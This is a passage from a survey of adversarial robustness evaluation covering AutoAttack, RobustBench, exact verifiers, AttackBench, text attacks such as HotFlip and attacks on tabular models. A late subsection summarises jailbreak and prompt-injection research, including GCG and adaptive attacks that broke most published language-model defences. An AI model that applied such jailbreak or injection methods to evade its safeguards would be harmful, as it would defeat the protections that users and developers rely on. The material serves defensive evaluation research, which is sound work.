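Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. AutoAttack's figure for the remaining network was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Robust accuracy fell from 56.4% to 53.1% for a TRADES network and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Wong's network, which was trained with random-start FGSM.

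The table gives the accuracy (%) of five of the networks under each attack. Four are CIFAR-10 networks tested with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, and the fifth is an MNIST network tested with a limit of 0.3.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
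| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

FAB was the strongest single attack on the third network but failed on every image for the fifth. Square Attack was the weakest on most CIFAR-10 networks but the strongest on all nine MNIST networks. Targeted APGD was the most consistent, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

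Combining different attacks increases computing time. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis et al., 2025) removed parts of AutoAttack and tested the rest on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a WideResNet trained with images from a diffusion model, the two APGD attacks fooled the network on 32.2% of the images. Adding FAB and Square Attack did not increase this percentage, but raised the average number of forward and backward passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. The results were almost the same on two other adversarially trained networks. But on a network with obfuscated gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

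Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks aren't worth the computation on ordinary robust networks. That advice is useful for repeated tests during development, but someone checking a new defence doesn't know beforehand whether its gradients are reliable.

### How RobustBench works

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The ranking covers CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with perturbations of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞. The attacker has full knowledge of the network. Separate rankings use average accuracy under common corruptions, which are natural kinds of image damage that no attacker has optimised.

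The benchmark excludes three kinds of defence, which closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient in the previous section:

- Networks whose input gradients are generally zero, such as those that quantise their inputs. The maintainers knew of no such defence with competitive robustness.
- Networks that make random choices during classification. Their answer to the same image can change from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy differs.
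- Networks that run an optimisation before they answer, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through that process is difficult or very expensive.

A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which its designers may share privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack on it themselves. They can list a network temporarily without a copy, but they mark its score as unverified. Networks with mathematical guarantees of robustness are also eligible, according to RobustBench's documentation.

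Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the ranking lists both figures. The maintainers also made AutoAttack flag its result as possibly unreliable if Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the white-box attacks by more than 0.2 points. This warning is based on one of Athalye's signs of obfuscated gradients.

The k-Winners-Take-All network prompted this warning. Repeating Square Attack 30 times reduced its accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. Tramèr's adaptive attack almost completely broke a network with the same kind of defence, so the repeated attack was probably still too weak. Evaluators who saw the warning had to find a better attack themselves.

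### Scores on the leaderboard

The leading robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.87% in late 2020 and 66.56% in 2021. MeanSparse had the highest accuracy, 75.28%, of the 98 networks in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison for this setting. According to an August 2025 record, the RobustBench code repository had not changed since that March, so a more robust network may be missing from the ranking.

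In their 2020 retest, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 27.6% on ImageNet for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. AutoAttack changed 56% of the network's correct predictions. Later networks, such as the Swin-L in Djilani's study, are much harder to attack. AutoAttack's success rate against the Swin-L was 26% at the same budget, although the two tests used different images.

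### Objections and replies

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large. It reports that simple detectors recognise the images AutoAttack perturbs almost perfectly at this budget, so a real attacker would rarely succeed. It also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases.

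The RobustBench paper defends its perturbation budgets as established values, small enough that the correct label should not change. It describes robustness to small ℓp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, and warns that a good score does not guarantee safety in practice. Bartoldson's study casts some doubt on the claim about labels, because people disagreed with about a tenth of them. The detection result is a weaker objection, because AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors and Tramèr's group defeated a detector once they designed an attack against it.

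A single large budget also makes it hard to compare networks without robust training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD instead because AutoAttack reduced almost all such networks to below 10% accuracy. In two of its training set-ups, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant. A smaller budget would distinguish these networks without the risk that a weak attack would overstate the robustness of those with poor gradients.

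The choice of norms similarly limits the ranking. *Auto-ART* reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points across ten models, which fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training protects mainly against attacks in the norm used for training. RobustBench's maintainers listed sparse perturbations and combinations of norms as possible additions. The AutoAttack project released an ℓ1 version in March 2021.

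Designers may also learn to resist these four attacks without making their networks more robust. The maintainers rely on the warning and on outside evaluations to prevent this. They argue on RobustBench's website that adaptive attacks are valuable but slow and impossible to standardise, and that fixed attacks can estimate robustness accurately if the benchmark restricts which defences may enter. For the leading networks in 2021, an additional attack with many targets lowered AutoAttack's figures by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. This is reassuring about adversarially trained networks, but the additional attack also uses gradients and could miss the same weaknesses as AutoAttack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

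The exclusions may bias the ranking against good ideas. The maintainers accept this risk and say they will relax the rules when a reliable standard test exists for the excluded defences. For randomised networks, Croce and Hein had already tried a modified AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients per step. It omits FAB, whose examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness can undo them. Under this attack, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all nine tests, and more than 10 points lower in seven.

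Evidence on defences that optimise while classifying also supports the maintainers' caution. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of these defences with attacks suited to each one. None was significantly more robust than a fixed network, and some weakened the underlying network while making it slower. The researchers still consider the approach promising and recommend specific steps for testing it.

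## Direct comparisons of the attacks

AutoAttack's four attacks often gave very different results on the same network, and an evaluator who runs all four still does not know how many adversarial examples they missed. Researchers can judge an attack more directly in two ways. On a small network, they can compute the exact answer and measure how far the attack falls short. On a large one, they can run many attacks under the same conditions and compare each with the best result any of them found.

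### Exact answers on small networks

A complete verifier either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. This is possible for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear, and a standard algorithm can find the nearest adversarial example for that pattern. A network with only 72 units has about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore rule out large groups at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

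In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the verifier Reluplex to check the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 units and an accuracy of 97%. They took ten images, ran the attack towards each of the nine wrong classes, and then used Reluplex to check whether a closer example existed. They located the true minimum distance to within 0.001 by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances. They did the same for a copy of the network trained with Mądry's method. Many searches ran out of time, and the table covers only those that finished.

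| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Carlini–Wagner distance | Exact minimum | Average reduction per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the second row, where too few searches finished, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum distance on average. This error matters when the budget lies between the minimum distance and the distance the attack finds. For an image with the distances in the first row, the network would appear to withstand the attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, although an adversarial example exists at 0.038.

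The errors on individual images were often larger, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack had found. For one image of a 9, it was between 21% and 47% smaller, depending on the target class. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. The attack found the exact solution if the researchers first took a small step towards it. Random first steps did not help much, which suggests that random restarts, the usual remedy for local minima, would have missed these examples too.

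Carlini and colleagues argue that their result supports Mądry's conjecture that first-order attacks are universal. The support is indirect, because they did not test PGD or any other fixed-budget attack. On the ordinary network, the searches that finished were mostly those with short distances. The average Carlini–Wagner distance in ℓ∞ was 0.042 for the 38 that finished, compared with 0.063 for all 90, so the attack's accuracy is less certain on images further from the decision boundary.

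The evidence about adversarial training is stronger. For the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished on both networks, training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Since these distances are exact, no future attack can find closer adversarial examples for those inputs. The Carlini–Wagner attack overshot the minimum by similar amounts on both networks, so training had not just made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. In seven of the 35 cases, though, training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

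Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact verification practical for much larger networks. A mixed integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and x lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. A variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, turns the unit into four linear conditions:

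y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

These constraints force the unit's output y to equal its input x when a = 1 and to be zero when a = 0. If the bounds on x show that it cannot change sign within the attacker's budget, the unit is always on or always off and doesn't need the variable a. Tighter bounds therefore leave fewer on/off patterns to search.

With this approach, Tjeng and colleagues verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. The classifier's robust accuracy was therefore exactly 95.62%, and no attack could have overstated it by more than 4.38 percentage points. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, their complete search also found adversarial examples that a strong first-order attack missed.

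A WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture for robust CIFAR-10 networks, has more than two million ReLUs. For networks of that size, researchers have mostly had to compare attacks with one another.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to compare attacks fairly. Papers that propose a new attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they differ in the networks, code and amount of computation they use. AttackBench tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. It runs them against five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, some with defences. All the attacks are untargeted.

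AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running but cannot make progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far, which avoids the common programming error of returning only the last one.

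AttackBench compares fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks by having both search for the smallest perturbation. It runs each fixed-budget attack ten times, using the doubling-and-halving search from the first section, with the budget starting at 1/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each has about 100 gradient steps, whereas a minimum-norm attack can use 1,000 steps in a single run.

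The benchmark then plots robust accuracy against the budget for each attack and measures the area under the curve. A better attack has a smaller area because accuracy falls sooner. For comparison, AttackBench builds a best-known curve from the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. An attack's optimality score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best-known curve. The benchmark reports the score as a percentage, averaged over the networks for each dataset.

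Suppose a network classifies four images correctly and the smallest known perturbations for them are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then ε₀ is 0.4, and A* is the average of the four distances, 0.25. If an attack finds perturbations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.36 and 0.5, the last counts as 0.4 because it exceeds ε₀, so the attack's area is 0.265. Its score is (0.4 − 0.265)/(0.4 − 0.25), or 90%.

The score depends heavily on the image furthest from the decision boundary. If we add a fifth image with a distance of 4 for both the attack and the best-known curve, the attack's score rises from 90% to 99%, even though it is no better on the first four. A difference of a few points may therefore mean more on one network than on another. The best-known curve is also only an estimate, so if all the attacks miss the same adversarial example, as random starts did on the small MNIST network, an attack can score 100% without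 finding the true minimum.

### Which attacks came closest

The highest CIFAR-10 scores for each type of attack are as follows.

| Norm | Best fixed-budget attack | Best minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | PGD-ℓ0, 66.7% | σ-zero, 98.4% |
| ℓ1 | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% | PDPGD, 93.2% |
| ℓ2 | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | PDPGD, 90.8% |

Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) is a minimum-norm attack that updates the balance between distance and misclassification as it runs, so it does not need the Carlini–Wagner attack's separate search for the constant c. APGD-ℓ1 is the ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD.

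Neither type of attack is best in every norm. Minimum-norm attacks have a large lead in ℓ0, while targeted APGD leads by almost seven points in ℓ∞, despite having to spread its computation over ten budgets. The results are similar on ImageNet, where the leaders are σ-zero in ℓ0 with 99.8%, DDN in ℓ2, and targeted APGD in ℓ∞ with 99.2%. The order changes in ℓ1, where APGD reaches 98% and PDPGD 97.3%, but APGD takes about three times as long.

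The tie between DDN and APGD in ℓ2 comes from averaging over five networks. On a network trained to have mathematical guarantees of robustness, DDN scored 88.7% and APGD 81.1%. On a k-Winners-Take-All network, whose gradients are unreliable, DDN scored 83.2% and APGD 92.8%. On the other three networks, they were within about 1.5 points of each other.

Average scores also understate how well some minimum-norm attacks perform in ℓ∞. FAB, the boundary-following attack in AutoAttack, scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on four of the networks but 0.6% on k-Winners-Take-All. Croce and Hein had also found that FAB failed on every image for a network of this kind. Without k-Winners-Take-All, FAB's average would be 97.8%, close to targeted APGD's 98.3%. On the adversarially trained network from Wang's group, targeted APGD scored 99.8% and the minimum-norm attack FMN scored 98.7%. The choice between fixed-budget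 and minimum-norm attacks therefore matters much less on a typical robust network than the average scores suggest, at least in ℓ∞.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise separate its size from the step length. None uses a fixed step length, and few use momentum or the Adam optimiser. These findings fit the earlier comparisons between DDN and Carlini–Wagner and between APGD and PGD. However, measuring how much each feature contributes would require changing one feature at a time rather than ranking finished attacks.

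### The Carlini–Wagner attack under a pass limit

The Carlini–Wagner attack ranked outside the top five in ℓ2, the norm for which it is best known. Its best implementation averaged about 82% on CIFAR-10, 11 percentage points below DDN. In ℓ∞ it averaged about 63%.

The pass limit puts this attack at a disadvantage. Most of the implementations in AttackBench use 10,000 steps by default for each of several values of c, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the whole search to fit within 2,000 passes. That leaves about 1,000 gradient computations to find both c and the perturbation. If the attack tries a poor value of c, it may run out of passes before it can try a better one.

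The limit on computation hurt the Carlini–Wagner attack more on some networks than on others. In ℓ2, the attack scored about 96% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and on Wang's network, close to the best attacks. On the network with mathematical guarantees, no version exceeded 61%. The limit is probably not the only reason for the low scores, since in Rony's ImageNet tests the attack ran far longer than DDN and still found larger perturbations. Because AttackBench compares attacks by their results for a fixed amount of computation, it does not show how well the Carlini–Wagner attack would do with all the steps it was designed to use.

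### Different code for the same attack

The choice of library could affect the score more than the choice of attack. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. Restarts usually make an attack stronger, but ART's version restarts from five random points by default, compared with one in the original, so it uses up its passes before the search reaches small budgets.

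The gap was similar on ImageNet. A version of APGD from another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% in ℓ2 and 97% in ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two versions had almost equal ℓ∞ scores on CIFAR-10, where the original was slightly ahead.

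The group also found programming errors. One library's DeepFool crashes on some batches of images, and one version of FMN crashes under the ℓ0 norm. An evaluator would notice a crash, but an unsuitable default setting gives a plausible number that overstates the model's robustness.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short follow-up, summarises these results and announces a public leaderboard but adds no new experiments. It attributes the 90.9% score for ℓ1 APGD to AdvLib instead of the original code. The first paper's scores for individual networks support attributing it to the original code, since AdvLib's version averages about 81%.

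### Failures with a high loss

AttackBench varies the algorithm, the code and the loss together. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the attack SDM in May 2026, focus on the loss. They study images for which PGD reaches a high cross-entropy without changing the prediction, while another attack changes it at a lower cross-entropy. The section on PGD mentions one such image.

| Altered image | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Correct logit minus highest wrong logit |
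|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | 0.402 |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | −0.503 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the first column of probabilities. PGD lowered the correct class's probability further in the first image, but the removed probability went to several wrong classes, and none of them overtook the correct one. In the second image, most of the removed probability went to a single class. The logit difference in the last column ranks the two images correctly, as would the Carlini–Wagner and DLR losses, which are both based on it.

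SDM, or sequential difference maximisation, tries to concentrate the probability on one wrong class. It divides the attack into stages, each of which starts where the previous one ended. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class, P_y. The second raises the highest probability among the wrong classes, P_τ, relative to P_y. Later stages also push down the third, fourth and fifth most likely classes. Until the attack succeeds, the third stage maximises

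(P_τ − P_y) / (P_τ − P₍₃₎),

where P₍₃₎ is the third-highest probability.

In the first altered image, the third-highest probability is 9.83%, so this expression is −10.01/10.41, or −0.96. Suppose the attack moves three percentage points from that class to the leading wrong class. P_τ rises to 23.24%, another class becomes third at 9.35%, and the expression rises to −0.50. Cross-entropy is still 1.196 because the correct class's probability has not changed, so PGD's loss would have shown no progress. A 500-step attack goes through the five stages four times, with 25 steps per stage.

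Liu and colleagues compared PGD with three other attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks to find out how often PGD fails despite reaching a higher loss. On a ResNet-18, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 190 images for which PGD failed. PGD's loss on these images was higher by 0.105 on average, and SDM failed on only 20 of them. They estimate that such failures occur for 1.5% to 3% of images. This may be slightly too high, because it counts every image on which PGD failed and the other attack succeeded, and PGD's loss may not have been higher on all of them.

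### PGD and Carlini–Wagner on the same images

Liu and colleagues also compared PGD and Carlini–Wagner image by image. On a ResNet-34 with Mądry's adversarial training and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the CIFAR-10 images. PGD alone succeeded on 1.84% and Carlini–Wagner alone on 1.57%. The two attacks had nearly the same success rate, but together they succeeded on 58.12% of the images. The study's success rates appear to include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, which makes the two attacks seem to agree more than they do. In its ImageNet tests, the "success rate" with no attack ranges from 21% to 49%.

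The two attacks differed much more on a network trained with MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 for two ResNet-34 networks, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.

| Training | Norm | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | APGD | SDM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | ℓ∞ | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% | 58.70% |
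| MART | ℓ∞ | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% | 55.10% |
| Mądry | ℓ2 | 71.12% | 70.26% | 71.95% | 72.64% | not reported |
| MART | ℓ2 | 60.42% | 48.60% | 62.05% | 68.02% | not reported |

On the MART network, Carlini–Wagner is five points stronger than PGD in ℓ∞ and almost twelve points weaker in ℓ2. We would expect the ℓ∞ result if cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking this network. Replacing PGD with APGD adds less than one point, while the attacks with other losses do much better. The study does not specify which loss its APGD used, but it was probably cross-entropy, because the results are so close to PGD's. In Croce and Hein's tests, too, changing the loss had a larger effect than automating the step length.

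The ℓ2 result probably reflects a weakness in the study's version of Carlini–Wagner. Liu and colleagues modified the original minimum-norm attack to keep its perturbations within PGD's budget. On the network trained with Mądry's method, the modified attack's ℓ2 success rate was 94.27% at a budget of 2, 94.73% at 2.5 and 94.74% at 3, while PGD's rose to 99.99%. Athalye lists a success rate that stops rising as the budget grows as one sign of a faulty attack. The original attack had succeeded on every image in Carlini and Wagner's own tests. We therefore cannot use these figures to determine whether fixed-budget attacks are better than minimum-norm attacks in ℓ2.

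The evidence for SDM is mixed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it beat PGD by about five points on average across the ResNet-34 networks, and at 8/255 it came close to AutoAttack with 15% to 20% of the computation. AutoAttack was stronger on six of the eight ResNet-34 networks in that comparison, by up to 0.67 points. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised AutoAttack's success rate by 0.41 points on average, which suggests SDM finds some adversarial examples that the standard combination misses.

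Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, SDM, and some of their choices favoured it. They picked the number of stages and steps by measuring success on networks trained with Mądry's method and MART, then used the same types of network in the main comparison. For attacks of 20 or more steps, this choice changed the results by only a few tenths of a point, so it cannot explain most of SDM's lead over PGD, but it could affect the much smaller differences from AutoAttack. They also report that SDM did best at every budget they tested, but their CIFAR-10 figures show APGD ahead at ℓ∞ budgets of 16/255 and above and at ℓ2 budgets of 1.5 and above.

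SDM was tested on networks whose gradients seem to be usable, and a better loss would not help where a defence has made gradients useless. Part of AutoAttack's extra computation runs Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

### What the path of an attack adds

The comparisons so far use only an attack's final result. Durgule's study of the path PGD takes compared two clothing classifiers adversarially trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average losses rose in similar ways during the attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440.

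Durgule contrasts the similarity of the two networks' loss curves with their very different robust accuracies, 8.35% and 68.24%. But those accuracies are for a budget of 0.2, while the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At 0.1 the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so we should expect similar loss curves. The result is therefore much weaker evidence against using loss curves than it first appears.

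The same problem affects the study's preferred measure, the number of steps before the first misclassification. This measure clearly separates both robust networks from the ordinary one, which usually failed after the first step, but at a budget of 0.1 it can separate the robust networks from each other only modestly. About 85% of the correctly classified images survived the full attack on one robust network and 89% on the other, calculated by dividing each network's robust accuracy by its ordinary accuracy.

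The direction of the gradient differed more. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. A steady gradient makes an attack easier to run, but the network trained at 0.2, whose gradient was less steady, was also more robust at the larger budget. Its gradients may have made PGD less effective, in which case its robust accuracy is overstated. The study cannot rule this out because it used only PGD, with 20 steps and three restarts. A test with AutoAttack, which Durgule suggests for future work, would help settle the question.

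## Text models, tabular data and real-world attackers

Nearly all the results so far come from images and ℓp budgets, and how much they imply about another attacker depends on which changes that attacker can make. Suppose someone can alter a photograph in any way that leaves its subject recognisable. If small ℓ∞ perturbations also leave it recognisable, this attacker can use every adversarial example within the budget, as well as changes outside it. A network's true robust accuracy within the budget is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against this attacker, so a network with 40% at 8/255 will score 40% or less. Even a network with high robust accuracy could score as low as 0%, because the budget excludes some of the changes this attacker can make. For text and tables, the upper limit itself may not hold, since a small numerical change can produce something that is not a text or a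 possible record.

### Ranking substitutions with a gradient

A text classifier takes as input a sequence of tokens, which may be characters, words or parts of words. It can represent each character as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position for that character and 0 everywhere else. The attacker can compute an input gradient for these vectors, but a small step along it gives a vector with, for example, 0.97 in the position for "d" and 0.03 in the position for "P", which doesn't represent any character. The smallest valid substitution replaces a whole character, so no substitution corresponds to one of PGD's small steps.

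Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose the replacement. At each position in the text, the gradient has one entry for every character in the alphabet. The estimated rise in the loss from replacing character a with character b is

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

This is the same linear approximation as in FGSM, applied to a discrete jump from one character to another. If the entry for "d" is 0.2 and the entry for "P" is 1.1, the estimated gain from replacing "d" with "P" is 0.9. A single backward pass gives this estimate for every replacement at every position. For a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, testing each replacement directly would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 forward passes.

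Replacing a character is a large change to the input, so the gradient-based estimate of its effect may be wrong. The best second change may also depend on the first. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts, runs the classifier on them, computes new gradients and continues from there. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a news item Science and Technology with 95% probability, instead of World with 57%.

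HotFlip, when limited to changing 10% of a text's characters (an ℓ0 limit), fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when the classifier had to be 90% confident in the wrong class. When 50% confidence was enough, the attack changed 4.2% of the characters on average. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% on the altered texts. Ebrahimi's group calls HotFlip a "gradient-based optimization method", which places it among both gradient-based and optimisation-based attacks. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), later researchers used white-box access to find universal triggers, which can also fool other models.

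Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared ways of training the classifier. One method adds norm-limited noise to the embeddings, the vectors the network stores for each character.

| Training | Error on unaltered texts | HotFlip success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Adversarial noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

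Training against small continuous perturbations gave some protection against real character changes, but much less than training on those changes. HotFlip training had an advantage because the test used the same kind of change.

The number of words changed in a text is a poor measure of how much its meaning has changed. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes only one word, but it should change the classifier's answer. Ebrahimi's group therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and excluded common function words. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that a sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. Much of the gap between 2% and over 90% probably comes from the rules about which changes are allowed, although the classifiers and datasets also differ.

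### Testing defences for language models

Research on text attacks has since moved to large language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in material the model reads for a user. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG, a gradient-guided search over discrete tokens. Others now commonly use it to test defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

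In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. The 2026 conference version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. An image attack succeeds when the label changes, but a harmful answer has no formal definition. Researchers therefore optimise a substitute objective and often ask another language model to judge the result. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly without stopping the harmful answers that the judge misses.

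Rando's group describes discrete optimisation against language models as "extremely inefficient and close to random search". People find the strongest attacks on these models, whereas algorithms outperform people at attacking image models. Discrete inputs alone may not explain the difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applied GCG to a malware detector and found that the gradient identified the important changes well. Testing many more candidates at each step brought little improvement.

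Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with adaptive attacks. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search guided by a language model, and an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' designers had reported rates near zero. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of those from the genetic search. Against another, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with that knowledge.

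Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their evidence for this ranking is limited, because they seldom ran every method on the same defence. In one case where they report both, gradient search succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The comparison with people is clearer. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the genetic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. Because the human result pools all participants' attempts, it doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the program.

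Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but they see little improvement in the worst case. They also discuss a more favourable view, that the field has finally moved from a toy problem to attackers without artificial limits. For scientific work, they still recommend narrow, well-defined problems like the ℓp problem, because researchers can measure progress on them.

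### Tables have rules

Tabular data has constraints that images lack. A loan applicant cannot change their age, and the debt-to-income ratio must match the debt and income columns. An attack that shifts every column by 0.03 would violate both constraints. It would also turn a category such as "married" into 0.97 of one status and 0.03 of another.

Even a valid row may describe something the attacker cannot create. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, notes that gradient attacks on extracted features are useful only if the attacker can make the changes in practice. For the same reason, Biggio's attacker was limited to adding keywords to a PDF.

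Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much such rules matter. They trained CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, to recognise network intrusions from four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. It reached 99.74% accuracy. They then ran three black-box attacks (the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO) on 1,000 test records, using both the original versions and versions that repair each field afterwards. A fourth attack, A2PM, uses information about the data's distribution and follows rules for each field from the start. They could not run the Carlini–Wagner attack because the trees provide no gradient.

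Silva's group also gave less weight to results from unrealistic records. A success counts in full up to a threshold distance from the original record, and progressively less beyond it. The table shows the share of predictions that each untargeted attack changed.

| Attack | Original version | Original version, adjusted for realism | Version with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 0.12% | 42.9% |
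| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 0.1% | 9.4% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM | – | – | 89.2% |

The original version of HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in fields that can only hold 0 or 1. ZOO probably failed because a decision tree's output is constant between thresholds, so the small differences in output that ZOO measures are zero. A2PM was the strongest and fastest attack, taking 0.17 seconds for all the records, compared with 196 seconds for HopSkipJump with rules.

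These rules are still looser than those an intruder faces. The repair step treats each field separately, so it would accept a UDP flow with the state "reset", which only TCP connections have. Replacing both the protocol and the state uses only 4 of the threshold of about 4.03, so an attack can do this without penalty. The study did not test whether the altered traffic would still carry out the intrusion. Silva and colleagues leave further constraints on linked features to future work. An altered record that fools the model is a real attack only if somebody could produce it, so 89.2% may overstate the model's weakness.

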